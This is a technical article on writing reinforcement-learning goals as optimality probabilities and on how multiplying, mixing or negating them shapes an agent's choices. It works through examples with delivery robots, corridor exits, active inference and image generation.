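# Combining Goals by Multiplying or Mixing Optimality Likelihoods and Soft Value Functions

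## How a goal is written as a probability

Reinforcement learning and optimal control are closely related fields that study how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, should choose its actions over time. Both usually express the agent's goal as a reward, a number for each situation and action that is higher for better ones. We can also express the same goal by giving each situation and action a probability of counting as "optimal". Choosing actions then becomes a problem of statistical inference, in which we assume that everything the agent did was optimal and infer which actions would explain that.

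Once goals are written as probabilities, we can multiply them, average them, or compute the probability that a goal fails. Researchers have combined goals in these ways for robots, game worlds, generative models and language models. The older method is to take a weighted sum of rewards, and it is not obvious how much the probabilistic operations offer beyond that.

### States, rewards and values

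A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. For a warehouse robot, it might be just the robot's location. An action is what the agent does in a state, and the dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. In an example from *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026), the robot earns a reward of 1 at its target, 0 in an empty cell and −0.01 in a cell with an electrical hazard.

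A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Researchers often discount rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. This has the same effect as a 1 − γ chance at every step that the robot breaks down permanently and earns no more reward.

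The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a. If the agent acts optimally, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) available. These relations, known as the Bellman equation, let one solve a long problem backwards, one step at a time.

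### The optimality variable

The probabilistic version adds one invented yes/no variable, O, to each step. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, define its probability as

p(O = yes | s, a) = exp( (r(s, a) − max r) / τ )

Here max r is the largest reward for any state and action, and subtracting it keeps the result at or below 1. The constant τ is the temperature, which converts reward into log-probability. The state and action with the largest reward have an optimality likelihood of 1, and the likelihood decreases exponentially as reward falls. At a low temperature this decrease is steep, so small differences in reward produce large differences in likelihood.

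Why an exponential? The reason shows up over a whole trajectory. Suppose O = yes at every one of T steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given this "observation" is proportional to its probability beforehand times the product of its T likelihoods. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so

p(trajectory | O = yes throughout) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp( total reward / τ )

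The subtracted maximum contributes the same factor to every trajectory of T steps, so it cancels. If trajectories can differ in length, it does not cancel, because the subtraction penalizes each extra step. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the standard tutorial on this approach, points out that when the dynamics are deterministic, the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their reward decreases.

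No one has shown that O's probability corresponds to anything in the world. Levine notes that one can delete the variable and keep exp(r/τ) as a weight without changing any result. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, say much the same of their own version, a "task variable" that records success, but keep it because they find it helpful. The likelihood also contains no more information than the reward, since taking its logarithm and multiplying by τ gives back the reward, up to a constant. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, so one cannot tell a strong preference from a low temperature by the likelihood alone. This matters when combining two goals with different scales.

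### Soft values and the Boltzmann policy

The formula above uses the probability of each trajectory before conditioning, which depends on a default way of behaving called the reference policy, π₀(a|s). This policy is often uniform, meaning every action is equally likely.

Now take a state s and ask for the probability that every step from here on is optimal, if the agent simply follows π₀. Assume for the moment that each action leads to one definite next state s′. For a given action, the answer is the likelihood of this step times the probability of future optimality from s′. For the state as a whole, it is the average over actions, weighted by π₀. Taking logarithms, multiplying by τ and dropping constants turns these two statements into the soft Bellman equation:

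Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

The second line differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum, and nothing else changes. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. As the temperature falls to zero, it becomes the ordinary maximum, provided that the reference policy π₀ gives every action some probability. At very high temperatures, it approaches the average of the Q-values under π₀.

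Bayes' rule also delivers the policy. The probability of an action, given that everything from here on is optimal, is its reference probability times the ratio of the two future-optimality probabilities:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ )

This is the Boltzmann policy. Better actions get exponentially more probability, but no action that π₀ allows drops to zero.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls the exponential of the soft value, z(s) = exp(V(s)/τ), the desirability of a state. Up to a constant factor, it is the probability of future optimality, at least when the dynamics are deterministic. Written in terms of z, the soft Bellman equation contains only sums and products, with no logarithm or maximum, which makes some combinations of goals easy to solve.

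Todorov's coin-toss example can be restated as a choice between two actions, A and B, with rewards 0 and −1. The temperature is 1, and the reference policy picks each action half the time. The optimality likelihoods are 1 for A and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for B. Their average under the reference policy is the desirability, z ≈ 0.68, so the soft value is log 0.68 ≈ −0.38. The Boltzmann policy picks B with probability 0.5 × 0.37 / 0.68 ≈ 0.27.

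Why would an optimal agent choose the worse action 27% of the time? Because its objective is no longer reward alone. As Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) − τ log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

On average, the second term is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes departures from the reference policy. Always picking A would earn the full reward of 0 but incur a penalty of 0.69. Staying with the reference policy incurs no penalty but earns −0.5. Picking B 27% of the time scores −0.38, better than either. At a temperature of 10, the penalty is weighted more heavily, and the agent picks B 47.5% of the time. At 0.1, it picks B about once in 22,000 choices.

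With a uniform reference policy, the divergence term is the same as a bonus for entropy, or randomness, apart from a constant, which is why the approach is usually called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine also observes that a non-uniform reference policy can always be moved into the reward, so the distinction between an agent's goal and its default behavior is partly a matter of notation. The choice still affects how policies combine, because multiplying two policies that share a reference policy counts that reference policy twice.

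### When the world is random

So far each action has led to one definite next state. With chance in the dynamics, exact conditioning on optimality goes wrong in an instructive way. The first line of the soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log E[ exp( V(s′) / τ ) ]

and the log of an average of exponentials favours the luckiest outcome. Take a temperature of 1 and compare a sure result worth −3 with a gamble that gives 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is −9, yet this formula rates it at about −2.3 and prefers it. The inference has assumed that everything turned out optimally, and good luck is one of the things that would explain that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

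Levine's fix is to hold the dynamics at their true probabilities and let only the policy change. The equation then uses the ordinary expected value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

Most current methods use this form. Its policy is not an exact answer to the inference problem, but the closest approximation that an agent with no control over random outcomes can achieve. Desirability is then only loosely a probability of future optimality. Todorov avoids the problem differently, by studying agents that choose the transition probabilities themselves and are penalized by the KL divergence from the system's "passive dynamics". Such an agent can make good outcomes more likely, so the exact formula is right for it. The strongest results on combining solved goals are for this special class of problems.

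### Where the idea came from

The same mathematics has appeared under several names, and the umbrella term is now "control as inference". Levine's tutorial credits Todorov, Toussaint's work on stochastic optimal control, Kappen's "KL control" and Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, all from roughly 2008 to 2012. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning by reinforcement, traces it back further, to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Attias in 2003.

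Researchers still commonly use the optimality variable. *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (Long, Solak and Ajoudani, 2026) uses it to control a robot arm that swings a rope around obstacles. The planner starts from a yes/no optimality variable for the whole trajectory, with a likelihood proportional to exp(−cost/temperature), and a prior over sequences of commands. It then keeps several good but different plans at once, in case an obstacle moves. In the obstacle tests, it performed about as well as earlier similar planners and cut planning time by 29% to 66%. The time saving comes from how the planner updates its set of plans, so it is only weak evidence for the optimality variable itself.

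Blumenthal and colleagues, who use the framework, concede that maximum entropy is a postulate and that no deeper principle forces it on an agent with a fixed reward. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that uncertainty about value estimates leads naturally to the same sort of policy update, without the added complexity of treating control as inference. The most concrete complaint is about exploration. Conditioning on O = yes gives an agent no information about parts of the world it has not visited, and the randomness of a Boltzmann policy is a poor substitute for curiosity. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that on some problems such an agent's shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This is a serious defect in a learning method, but it matters less for combining goals, which usually starts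 from goals the agent has already learned to pursue.

### Preferred outcomes in active inference

Active inference, a theory of brain function from computational neuroscience, also writes goals as probabilities, but it uses a prior in the agent's model of the world instead of an optimality variable. This prior is a probability distribution over the outcomes the agent would prefer to observe. In effect, the agent expects to observe the outcomes it prefers, and acts to bring them about. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model of this kind that needs no explicit reward function.

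One can translate between rewards and preferred probabilities by making an outcome's preferred probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two frameworks on this basis and traces their main difference to where value enters. Active inference puts value in a prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in a likelihood. The resulting objectives differ. Active inference scores a plan by its "expected free energy", which rewards the agent for reaching preferred outcomes and for gaining information about hidden states. Control as inference has no such information term. Kandemir and Çelikok add that the core theory leaves open how to weigh information against reward.

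The difference that matters more for combining goals is that a preferred-outcome distribution must sum to 1 over all outcomes, while optimality likelihoods need not. At a temperature of 1, two outcomes with rewards 0 and −1 have likelihoods of 1 and 0.37, but preferred probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If we add a third outcome as good as the first, the original two likelihoods don't change, but the preferred probabilities fall to 0.42 and 0.16. This doesn't affect the relative scores of outcomes when goals are multiplied, because normalization only rescales each goal by a constant. It does affect them when goals are averaged, because a goal that many outcomes satisfy spreads its probability across them and so contributes less to the score of each one.

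### Combining goals and combining solutions

Suppose an agent has two goals and must choose between left and right, again with a temperature of 1 and an even reference policy. The first goal gives left a reward of 0 and right a reward of −1, and the second goal swaps these rewards. Each goal alone is equivalent to the coin-toss problem, so its soft value is −0.38.

Multiplying the two optimality likelihoods adds the rewards, so in the composite goal both actions are worth −1. This goal is well defined, but the agent's choice makes no difference to the reward. Its soft value is −1, whereas solving the two component goals separately and adding their soft values gives −0.76. The sum is too high because each component solution assumes that the agent can favour the action with the higher reward under that goal, and the agent cannot favour both actions at once. If this choice comes at the end of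 a longer task, the error carries back into the Q-values of every earlier step.

Averaging the likelihoods instead gives each action (1 + 0.37)/2 ≈ 0.68, so the composite goal has a desirability of 0.68. This exactly equals the average of the component goals' desirabilities, which are 0.68 each.

Any operation for combining goals raises two separate questions. The first is which composite goal it defines, and whether anyone would want an agent to pursue it. The second is whether the solution to that goal follows from the solutions to its parts, or whether the agent has to learn it from scratch. Adamczyk and colleagues define a composite task without reference to its optimal Q-function. Its reward is any bounded, continuous function of the component rewards, and the states, actions and dynamics are unchanged. Earlier work had found exact solutions under restrictive assumptions about the dynamics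 or the rewards. Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that without those assumptions, the component solutions are not generally enough to solve the composite task, though they give upper and lower bounds on its value for a broad class of functions.

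## What multiplying, mixing and negating goals ask for

We can see which composite goal each operation defines by looking at a single choice, without planning. A delivery robot must take one of three corridors. Its goals are to arrive quickly and to avoid bumping into people. Each corridor has an optimality likelihood p₁ under the speed goal and p₂ under the safety goal.

Corridor A is short and crowded, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Corridor B is long and empty, with p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.9. Corridor C is middling in both length and crowding, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.4. No corridor reaches a likelihood of 1, because likelihoods are relative to the best reward available anywhere, which may not be available here. At a temperature of 1, likelihoods of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to rewards of about −0.11, −0.92 and −2.30, relative to that best reward.

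### Both goals at once

Multiplying the likelihoods gives A and B a score of 0.09 each and C a score of 0.16, so C ranks highest. For a single choice, multiplying likelihoods is equivalent to adding rewards, so the reward totals, −2.41 for A and B and −1.83 for C, give the same ranking. Raising the likelihoods to powers first, p₁^α × p₂^β, is equivalent to taking the usual weighted sum of rewards, αr₁ + βr₂.

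C is a compromise that is mediocre at both goals. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) illustrates the same effect with energy-based models, which assign lower energy to likelier outputs, so adding two models' energies multiplies their distributions. Two such models learned different sets of clusters in a plane. Samples from their product fell on a ring between the two sets, because no point was a peak of both distributions.

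### One goal at random, or at least one

An even mixture scores A and B at (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 and C at 0.4, so now C comes last. In terms of rewards, a mixture with weights w₁ and w₂ is a log-sum-exp:

r = τ log( w₁ exp(r₁/τ) + w₂ exp(r₂/τ) )

The even mixture is the robot's chance of success if a coin tossed after it sets off decides which goal counts. A robot that is excellent at one goal and hopeless at the other succeeds half the time, which beats C's 40%. This reward makes sense if one of the goals is the right one and the robot doesn't know which, but much less sense if both goals matter, since the robot can do well while ignoring one of them.

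These rankings describe an agent that always picks the top-scoring option. A Boltzmann policy with a uniform reference policy sometimes picks lower-scoring options too. It picks C 47% of the time under the product and 29% under the mixture.

How strongly the mixture favours extremes also depends on the temperature. If we keep the rewards and raise the temperature from 1 to 2, every likelihood becomes its square root, so 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.95, 0.63 and 0.32. The mixture then scores all three corridors at 0.63. Above that temperature C scores highest, as it does under the product, because the log-sum-exp moves towards a plain average of the rewards. At very low temperatures the mixture depends almost entirely on the higher of each corridor's two rewards.

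It is tempting to call the mixture "or", and Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, do so. They trained separate image models on separate concepts and combined them. Their "or" of two positions put an object at one position in 43% of images and at the other in 41%. That works well when an object cannot be in two places at once. But if one option can satisfy both goals, adding the likelihoods counts the overlap twice. Assuming that the two successes are independent, the probability of meeting at least one goal is

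1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

This gives 0.91 for A and B and 0.64 for C, the same order as the mixture. The two operations would order the corridors differently if there were a fourth, D, with 0.6 on both goals. The mixture gives D 0.6 and A 0.5, but D's chance of meeting at least one goal is 0.84, lower than A's 0.91. No fixed weights can make a mixture equal the chance of meeting at least one goal, because a mixture has no p₁p₂ term.

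### When successes go together

The product equals the probability of meeting both goals only if, once the robot has picked a corridor, success at one goal is independent of success at the other. That is often a bad assumption. For example, if the corridor happens to be empty that day, the robot is likely to be both fast and safe.

Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each goal and count the goal as met if the number is below its likelihood. If the two draws are independent, the probability of meeting both goals is the product of their likelihoods. If both goals share one draw, they are both met whenever it is below the smaller likelihood. This gives the highest possible probability of meeting both, the minimum of p₁ and p₂, which is 0.1 for A and B and 0.4 for C.

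The successes might also tend to exclude each other. Perhaps the robot hurries through corridor C on some days and creeps through it on others, and is never both fast and safe. The Fréchet bounds cover every possible dependence:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The probability of meeting both goals is between 0 and 0.1 for A and B, and between 0 and 0.4 for C. These ranges overlap, so the likelihoods alone do not establish that C is the best corridor for meeting both goals. The probability of meeting at least one goal lies between max(p₁, p₂) and min(1, p₁ + p₂), which is 0.9 to 1 for A and B and 0.4 to 0.8 for C. In this example, C is therefore less likely than A or B to meet at least one goal, whatever the dependence between the goals.

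The even mixture, (p₁ + p₂)/2, does not depend on whether the goals are independent. P(both) and P(at least one) always sum to p₁ + p₂, so the mixture is the average of those two probabilities. For C under independence, that is (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 0.4.

There is in general no correct way to specify how two optimality variables depend on each other, because the variables are invented and the reward functions fix only p₁ and p₂. Multiplying p₁ and p₂ amounts to choosing independence, while taking their minimum amounts to choosing maximal positive dependence.

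Decision analysts have a related model in which the question does have an answer. They treat the utility of a result as the probability that it meets an uncertain target, such as the best price a competitor will offer. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* proves that no one can tell whether an agent who obeys standard axioms of rational choice is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting such a target. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares several targets to the parts of a machine, which may be in series, so that all must work, or in parallel, so that one is enough.

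*Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* applies this kind of model to new products, where the targets for cost, quality and features might be the best that competitors achieve. It lets the targets depend on one another and studies how the degree of dependence changes expected utility. One could in principle estimate that dependence from the market, but one couldn't do the same for two invented variables. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that utilities can always be translated into targets for a single attribute with a bounded, nondecreasing utility, but not always for several attributes.

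We could also stop treating p as a chance. *Semantic Variational Bayes Based on Semantic Information G Theory* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes ordinary probabilities, which sum to 1 over the possible labels, from truth values, which have a maximum of 1 and need not sum to 1. For a satellite navigation device, the truth value of "the position is about here" is the exponential of minus a scaled squared error, which has the same form as an optimality likelihood. If p is a degree of truth, we no longer need to ask about independence, but we do have to choose a rule for "and". Fuzzy logic, the logic of partial truth, usually uses the minimum.

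Independence does not make it safe to multiply everything in sight. Suppose the factors are distributions over images, each conditioned on one concept. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) derives the correct rule for concepts c₁ and c₂ that are independent given the image x:

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) p(x | c₂) / p(x)

Both factors contain the prior p(x), so the rule divides by p(x) once. With M concepts, it divides by p(x)^(M − 1).

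### Three ways to negate a goal

Suppose the robot is carrying soup and should not go fast. There are at least three ways to negate the speed goal.

| Negation of the speed goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reflect the reward between its extremes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Divide by p₁ | 1.11 | 10 | 2.5 |

1 − p₁ is the probability that the optimality variable is "no". Reflection replaces the reward r with (highest reward + lowest reward − r). If the highest and lowest rewards come from the three corridors, A and B swap places. Dividing by p₁ flips the sign of the reward and gives scores above 1, which are not probabilities.

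All three methods reverse the original order of the corridors, but C scores two thirds as much as B under 1 − p₁ and a quarter as much under the other two. Those two differ only by a constant factor, because reflecting the reward makes the new likelihood a constant divided by p₁. They therefore rank options identically when we multiply the result by another goal, and their rankings can differ only when we mix the result with another goal.

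The larger difference is in what counts as success. Maximising 1 − p₁ means avoiding speed, and any clearly slow corridor does about equally well. One with p₁ = 0.1 scores 0.9, and one with p₁ = 0.001 scores 0.999. With reflection or division, the robot should instead be as slow as possible.

For example, suppose the robot's goal is "safe and not fast", and there is another corridor, E, with p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.02. If we multiply p₂ by 1 − p₁, B scores 0.81 and E scores 0.02. If we instead divide p₂ by p₁, B scores 0.9/0.1 = 9 and E scores 0.02/0.001 = 20, so the robot picks E because it is extremely slow, even though it is almost certainly unsafe.

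Researchers who build image generators nevertheless use division, with precautions. Du and colleagues divide by p^α, with α = 0.01, and always multiply by a second concept. Without the second concept, they got chaotic textures that lacked the unwanted concept but were useless. They also note that negation needs a context, since the opposite of "alive" may be "dead" but isn't "inanimate". A smaller α also helps in the robot example, where E ranks first only if α is above about 0.83.

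With these precautions, the method works fairly well. When Du and colleagues specified only an object's position, the object had a given colour in 20% of images. Negating that colour cut this to just under 10%. When they negated four colours together, the object had the fifth colour in 98% of images. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) also subtracts the unwanted concept's log-probability, with an adjustable weight. *Energy Generative Modeling* used a weight of 0.35 in the clusters demonstration, and 4,973 of 5,000 samples landed near the wanted clusters and none near the unwanted ones.

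Kobayashi and Yoshizawa use 1 − p for robot control. They condition on "not optimal" to define a bad policy, then train the robot to approach the optimal trajectories and move away from the bad ones. Because 1 − p depends on how far a value lies below the largest possible value, which is generally unknown, they multiply their training objective by a factor that makes this unknown cancel. This leaves a weight of exp(δ/τ) − 1 on each action, where δ measures how much better the action turned out than expected.

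### Shifting and rescaling a goal

Subtracting the same amount from every reward shouldn't normally change a decision. At a temperature of 1, subtracting 2.3 from each speed reward multiplies p₁ by 0.1 for every corridor. A much faster corridor in another building can have the same effect without any change to A, B or C, because it raises the best available reward and so lowers all three likelihoods.

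Doubling the speed rewards, measured from the best one, squares p₁ instead. The table compares the two changes.

| Operation | Scores of A, B, C | Best at first | Best after p₁ × 0.1 | Best after squaring p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09, 0.09, 0.16 | C | C | A |
| Even mixture | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | A or B | B | A or B |
| At least one (independent) | 0.91, 0.91, 0.64 | A or B | B | B |
| Minimum | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | C | A | C |

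Multiplying p₁ by 0.1 multiplies every product by 0.1, so the product's ranking stays the same. The mixture now scores A, B and C at 0.095, 0.455 and 0.22. B wins on safety because the speed likelihoods are too small to matter much. Under the minimum, A wins because speed is now the lower of the two likelihoods for every corridor, so it alone determines the ranking. A corridor that the robot can't use has therefore changed its choice, toward safety under the mixture and toward speed under the minimum.

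Squaring p₁ gives products of 0.081, 0.009 and 0.064, so A wins. This is the familiar problem with weighted sums, where a goal with larger rewards has more influence. The mixture still ties A and B at 0.455, but only by coincidence. Under the mixture, a corridor with 0.55 on both goals would beat them before the squaring and lose to them afterwards.

A goal's "weight" therefore means different things in the two operations. In a product, the weight is an exponent, which scales the rewards. In a mixture, it multiplies the likelihood, which is equivalent to adding τ log w to every reward, so cutting p₁ to a tenth has the same effect as changing the weights from 1:1 to 1:10. To multiply goals sensibly, we need to know how a unit of reward under one compares with a unit under the other. To mix them, we also need to know how their zero points compare, which is hard to establish when the rewards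 were chosen separately for each goal.

The same issue arises with generative models, where the unknown constant is the normaliser, the number that makes a distribution sum to 1. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) notes that sampling from a mixture of energy-based models requires the ratio of the models' normalisers. A diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, normally learns only the slope of the log-probability. The normaliser doesn't affect this slope, so such a model supports products and negations but not mixtures. Du and colleagues assumed that their models' normalisers were equal, and found that estimates of them were similar in practice. *Energy Generative Modeling* reports that a small mismatch between its two models skewed the mixture towards one of them.

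### Mixed preferences in active inference

Mixing goals can have a stranger effect in active inference, where a goal is a distribution over preferred outcomes. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) consider agents that fully observe the state of the world and minimise the KL divergence from their predicted outcomes to their preferred ones. This divergence equals the expected surprise of the outcomes under the agent's preferences minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so the agent gains by keeping its outcomes varied.

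Suppose one goal gives outcome X a preferred probability of 1, and another does the same for outcome Y. An even mixture of the two gives each outcome a preferred probability of 0.5. If the agent always produces X, its divergence from the mixture is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it produces X half the time and Y half the time, the divergence is 0, the lowest possible. The mixed goal therefore rewards variety, although neither original goal does. If optimality likelihoods are mixed instead, X, Y and any lottery between them all score 0.5.

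A maximum-entropy agent would randomise here too, but because it gets a bonus for random actions rather than varied outcomes. If three actions lead to X, to Y and to a fair coin toss between them, a maximum-entropy agent with an even reference policy picks each action a third of the time. The standard active inference scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe gives each plan a weight of exp(−divergence), which is 0.5 for X, 0.5 for Y and 1 for the coin toss. The agent then takes the action with the most weight, so it tosses the coin. The scheme scores each plan separately, so the agent couldn't earn the bonus for varied outcomes by choosing randomly between the two sure actions.

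Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this effect. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the zero-temperature limit, the plan with the least divergence also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) contrast this objective with one that maximises the average log-probability of outcomes under the agent's preferences. They gave both objectives a two-peaked preferred distribution, made by adding two bell curves. The predicted outcomes collapsed to a sharp spike at the highest peak under the log-probability objective, but matched the whole curve almost exactly under the divergence objective. A mixture of preferences can therefore mean "do whichever is best" or "do some of each",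 depending on the objective as well as the mixture.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports that there has been little study of how to choose a preferred distribution. It calls a goal "hard" if nearly all of its probability is on one state and "soft" if the probability is more spread out. By this definition, an even mixture of two hard goals is soft. On a three-by-three grid without intermediate goals, soft-goal agents reached the target 15% of the time and hard-goal agents 14.2%. But the soft goals spread preference around a single target, so the experiment did not test mixing two goals.

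Some evidence suggests that people like varied outcomes. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, asked 20 hungry volunteers to choose between snack lotteries. Every snack in a lottery was equally likely, and the researchers excluded snacks that a volunteer strongly liked or disliked. In the trials where the divergence model predicted a clear preference and expected utility predicted nearly even odds or the opposite preference, 75% of choices agreed with the divergence model. A second experiment with 19 volunteers replaced the snacks with coloured squares and again found a preference for variety.

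The snack experiment supports the divergence objective less strongly than it appears to. A lottery had higher entropy exactly when it contained more kinds of snack, so a simple preference for more variety would produce the same choices.

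## Mixing solved goals, which composes exactly

The delivery robot in the last section made a single choice, but over many steps it needs a plan, and a new composite goal would normally mean planning again from scratch. For one class of problems, if the robot has already solved each component goal, a weighted sum of those solutions solves the mixture exactly. Todorov proved this in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) for agents that directly choose the probabilities of their next state.

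### How the Bellman equation becomes linear

Todorov's agent replaces the passive dynamics p(s′|s), which apply if it does nothing, with probabilities of its own, u(s′|s), and pays τ times the KL divergence of u from p. It cannot move to a state that is impossible under p. The task stops when the agent reaches one of a set of end states, each of which has a final reward. Every other state has a running reward r(s), which is zero or negative. The Bellman equation is then

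V(s) = r(s) + max over u of ( E_u[V(s′)] − τ KL(u ‖ p) )

The maximum seems to require a search over every possible distribution, but we can find it by hand. Let G(s) = Σ p(s′|s) z(s′), which is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics, and define

u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s)

Substituting this definition shows that, for any u,

E_u[V(s′)] − τ KL(u ‖ p) = τ log G(s) − τ KL(u ‖ u*)

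A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore u*, and the maximum is τ log G(s). Putting this back into the Bellman equation and taking exponentials gives

z(s) = exp( r(s)/τ ) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) remark in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the exponential trick was known for over 30 years before anyone used it to solve control problems. The trick makes these problems much faster to solve. On a standard test problem, parking a car on a hill, the linear method was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two usual methods, and it produced an equally good controller.

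Linearity is also what lets us combine solutions. Take several goals that have the same passive dynamics, running rewards, end states and temperature, and differ only in their final rewards. Call their desirabilities z₁, z₂ and so on. Now define a composite goal whose desirability at every end state is Σ w_k z_k. In terms of final rewards, this is the log-sum-exp that defined a mixture in the last section. Then at every other state too,

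z(s) = Σ w_k z_k(s)

Each z_k satisfies the linear equation, so any weighted sum of them does too. This particular sum also matches the composite goal's desirability at the end states. Only one function meets both conditions, so the sum is the composite goal's desirability everywhere.

### A corridor with two exits

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with cells 0 to 4 and exits at 0 and 4. Without control, it moves left or right with equal probability. There are no running rewards, and the temperature is 1. Under the "left" goal, exit 0 has a desirability of 1 and exit 4 has a desirability of 0.1, which correspond to final rewards of 0 and −2.30. The "right" goal swaps the values for the two exits.

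With no running rewards, the linear equation sets the desirability z of each inner cell to the average of its two neighbours' values, so z falls in a straight line from one exit to the other.

| | Exit 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left goal | 1 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| Right goal | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

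The even mixture has a desirability of 0.55 everywhere, and therefore a soft value of −0.60. This is right because the mixture makes both exits equally good, so the robot has no reason to steer.

How should the robot combine the two controllers it already has? Putting the weighted sum into the formula for u* gives

u*(s′|s) = Σ m_k(s) u*_k(s′|s), where m_k(s) = w_k z_k(s) / Σ w_j z_j(s)

The composite controller is a weighted average of the component controllers, with weights that depend on the state. A component gets more weight in states where it is expected to do well on its own goal.

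In cell 1, the left goal's controller moves left with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.775 ≈ 0.65, and the right goal's controller with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.325 ≈ 0.15. Their weights are 0.775/1.1 ≈ 0.70 and 0.325/1.1 ≈ 0.30. The weighted average is exactly 0.5, the same as in the random walk. If the robot had averaged the two controllers equally, it would have moved left about 40% of the time, incurring a penalty for steering away from the nearer exit with no benefit.

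Dvijotham and Todorov write the same rule as a sum with fixed weights, which can mislead because their "controls" are multipliers on the passive dynamics that have not yet been normalised into probabilities. Normalising them makes the weights depend on the state again.

### Which goals a set of solutions covers

Todorov allows negative weights as long as the resulting desirability is positive at every end state, so we can combine the two solved goals in the corridor into many goals that no mixture with positive weights could express. For example, weights of about 1.01 on the left goal and −0.10 on the right goal give exit 0 a desirability of 1 and exit 4 a desirability as close to 0 as we like. The robot's goal is then to leave by exit 0 and practically never by exit 4.

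We can also choose component goals that combine to match any final rewards. We give each end state its own goal, with a desirability of 1 there and 0 at the other end states. In the corridor, the goal for exit 0 has desirabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in cells 1, 2 and 3. With these goals, the desirabilities for any final rewards are a weighted sum of the component desirabilities, and the weights are the desirabilities we want at the end states. This includes a goal that adds the final rewards of two others, because we can add the rewards first and then compute the weights from the total. We are therefore limited to mixtures when we only have the solutions to the two original goals, but not when we have solved one goal for every end state, which may mean solving thousands.

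*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a stored table of this kind, the "default representation". An agent that has learned the table once and knows the transition probabilities can compute the optimal values for any new set of final rewards. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose that the brain reuses a similar map of future events. Their model can replan quickly when goals change but is biased towards its default behaviour, and they connect this bias to human habits and the effort of overriding them. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with the same class of problems and describes the passive dynamics as a default policy.

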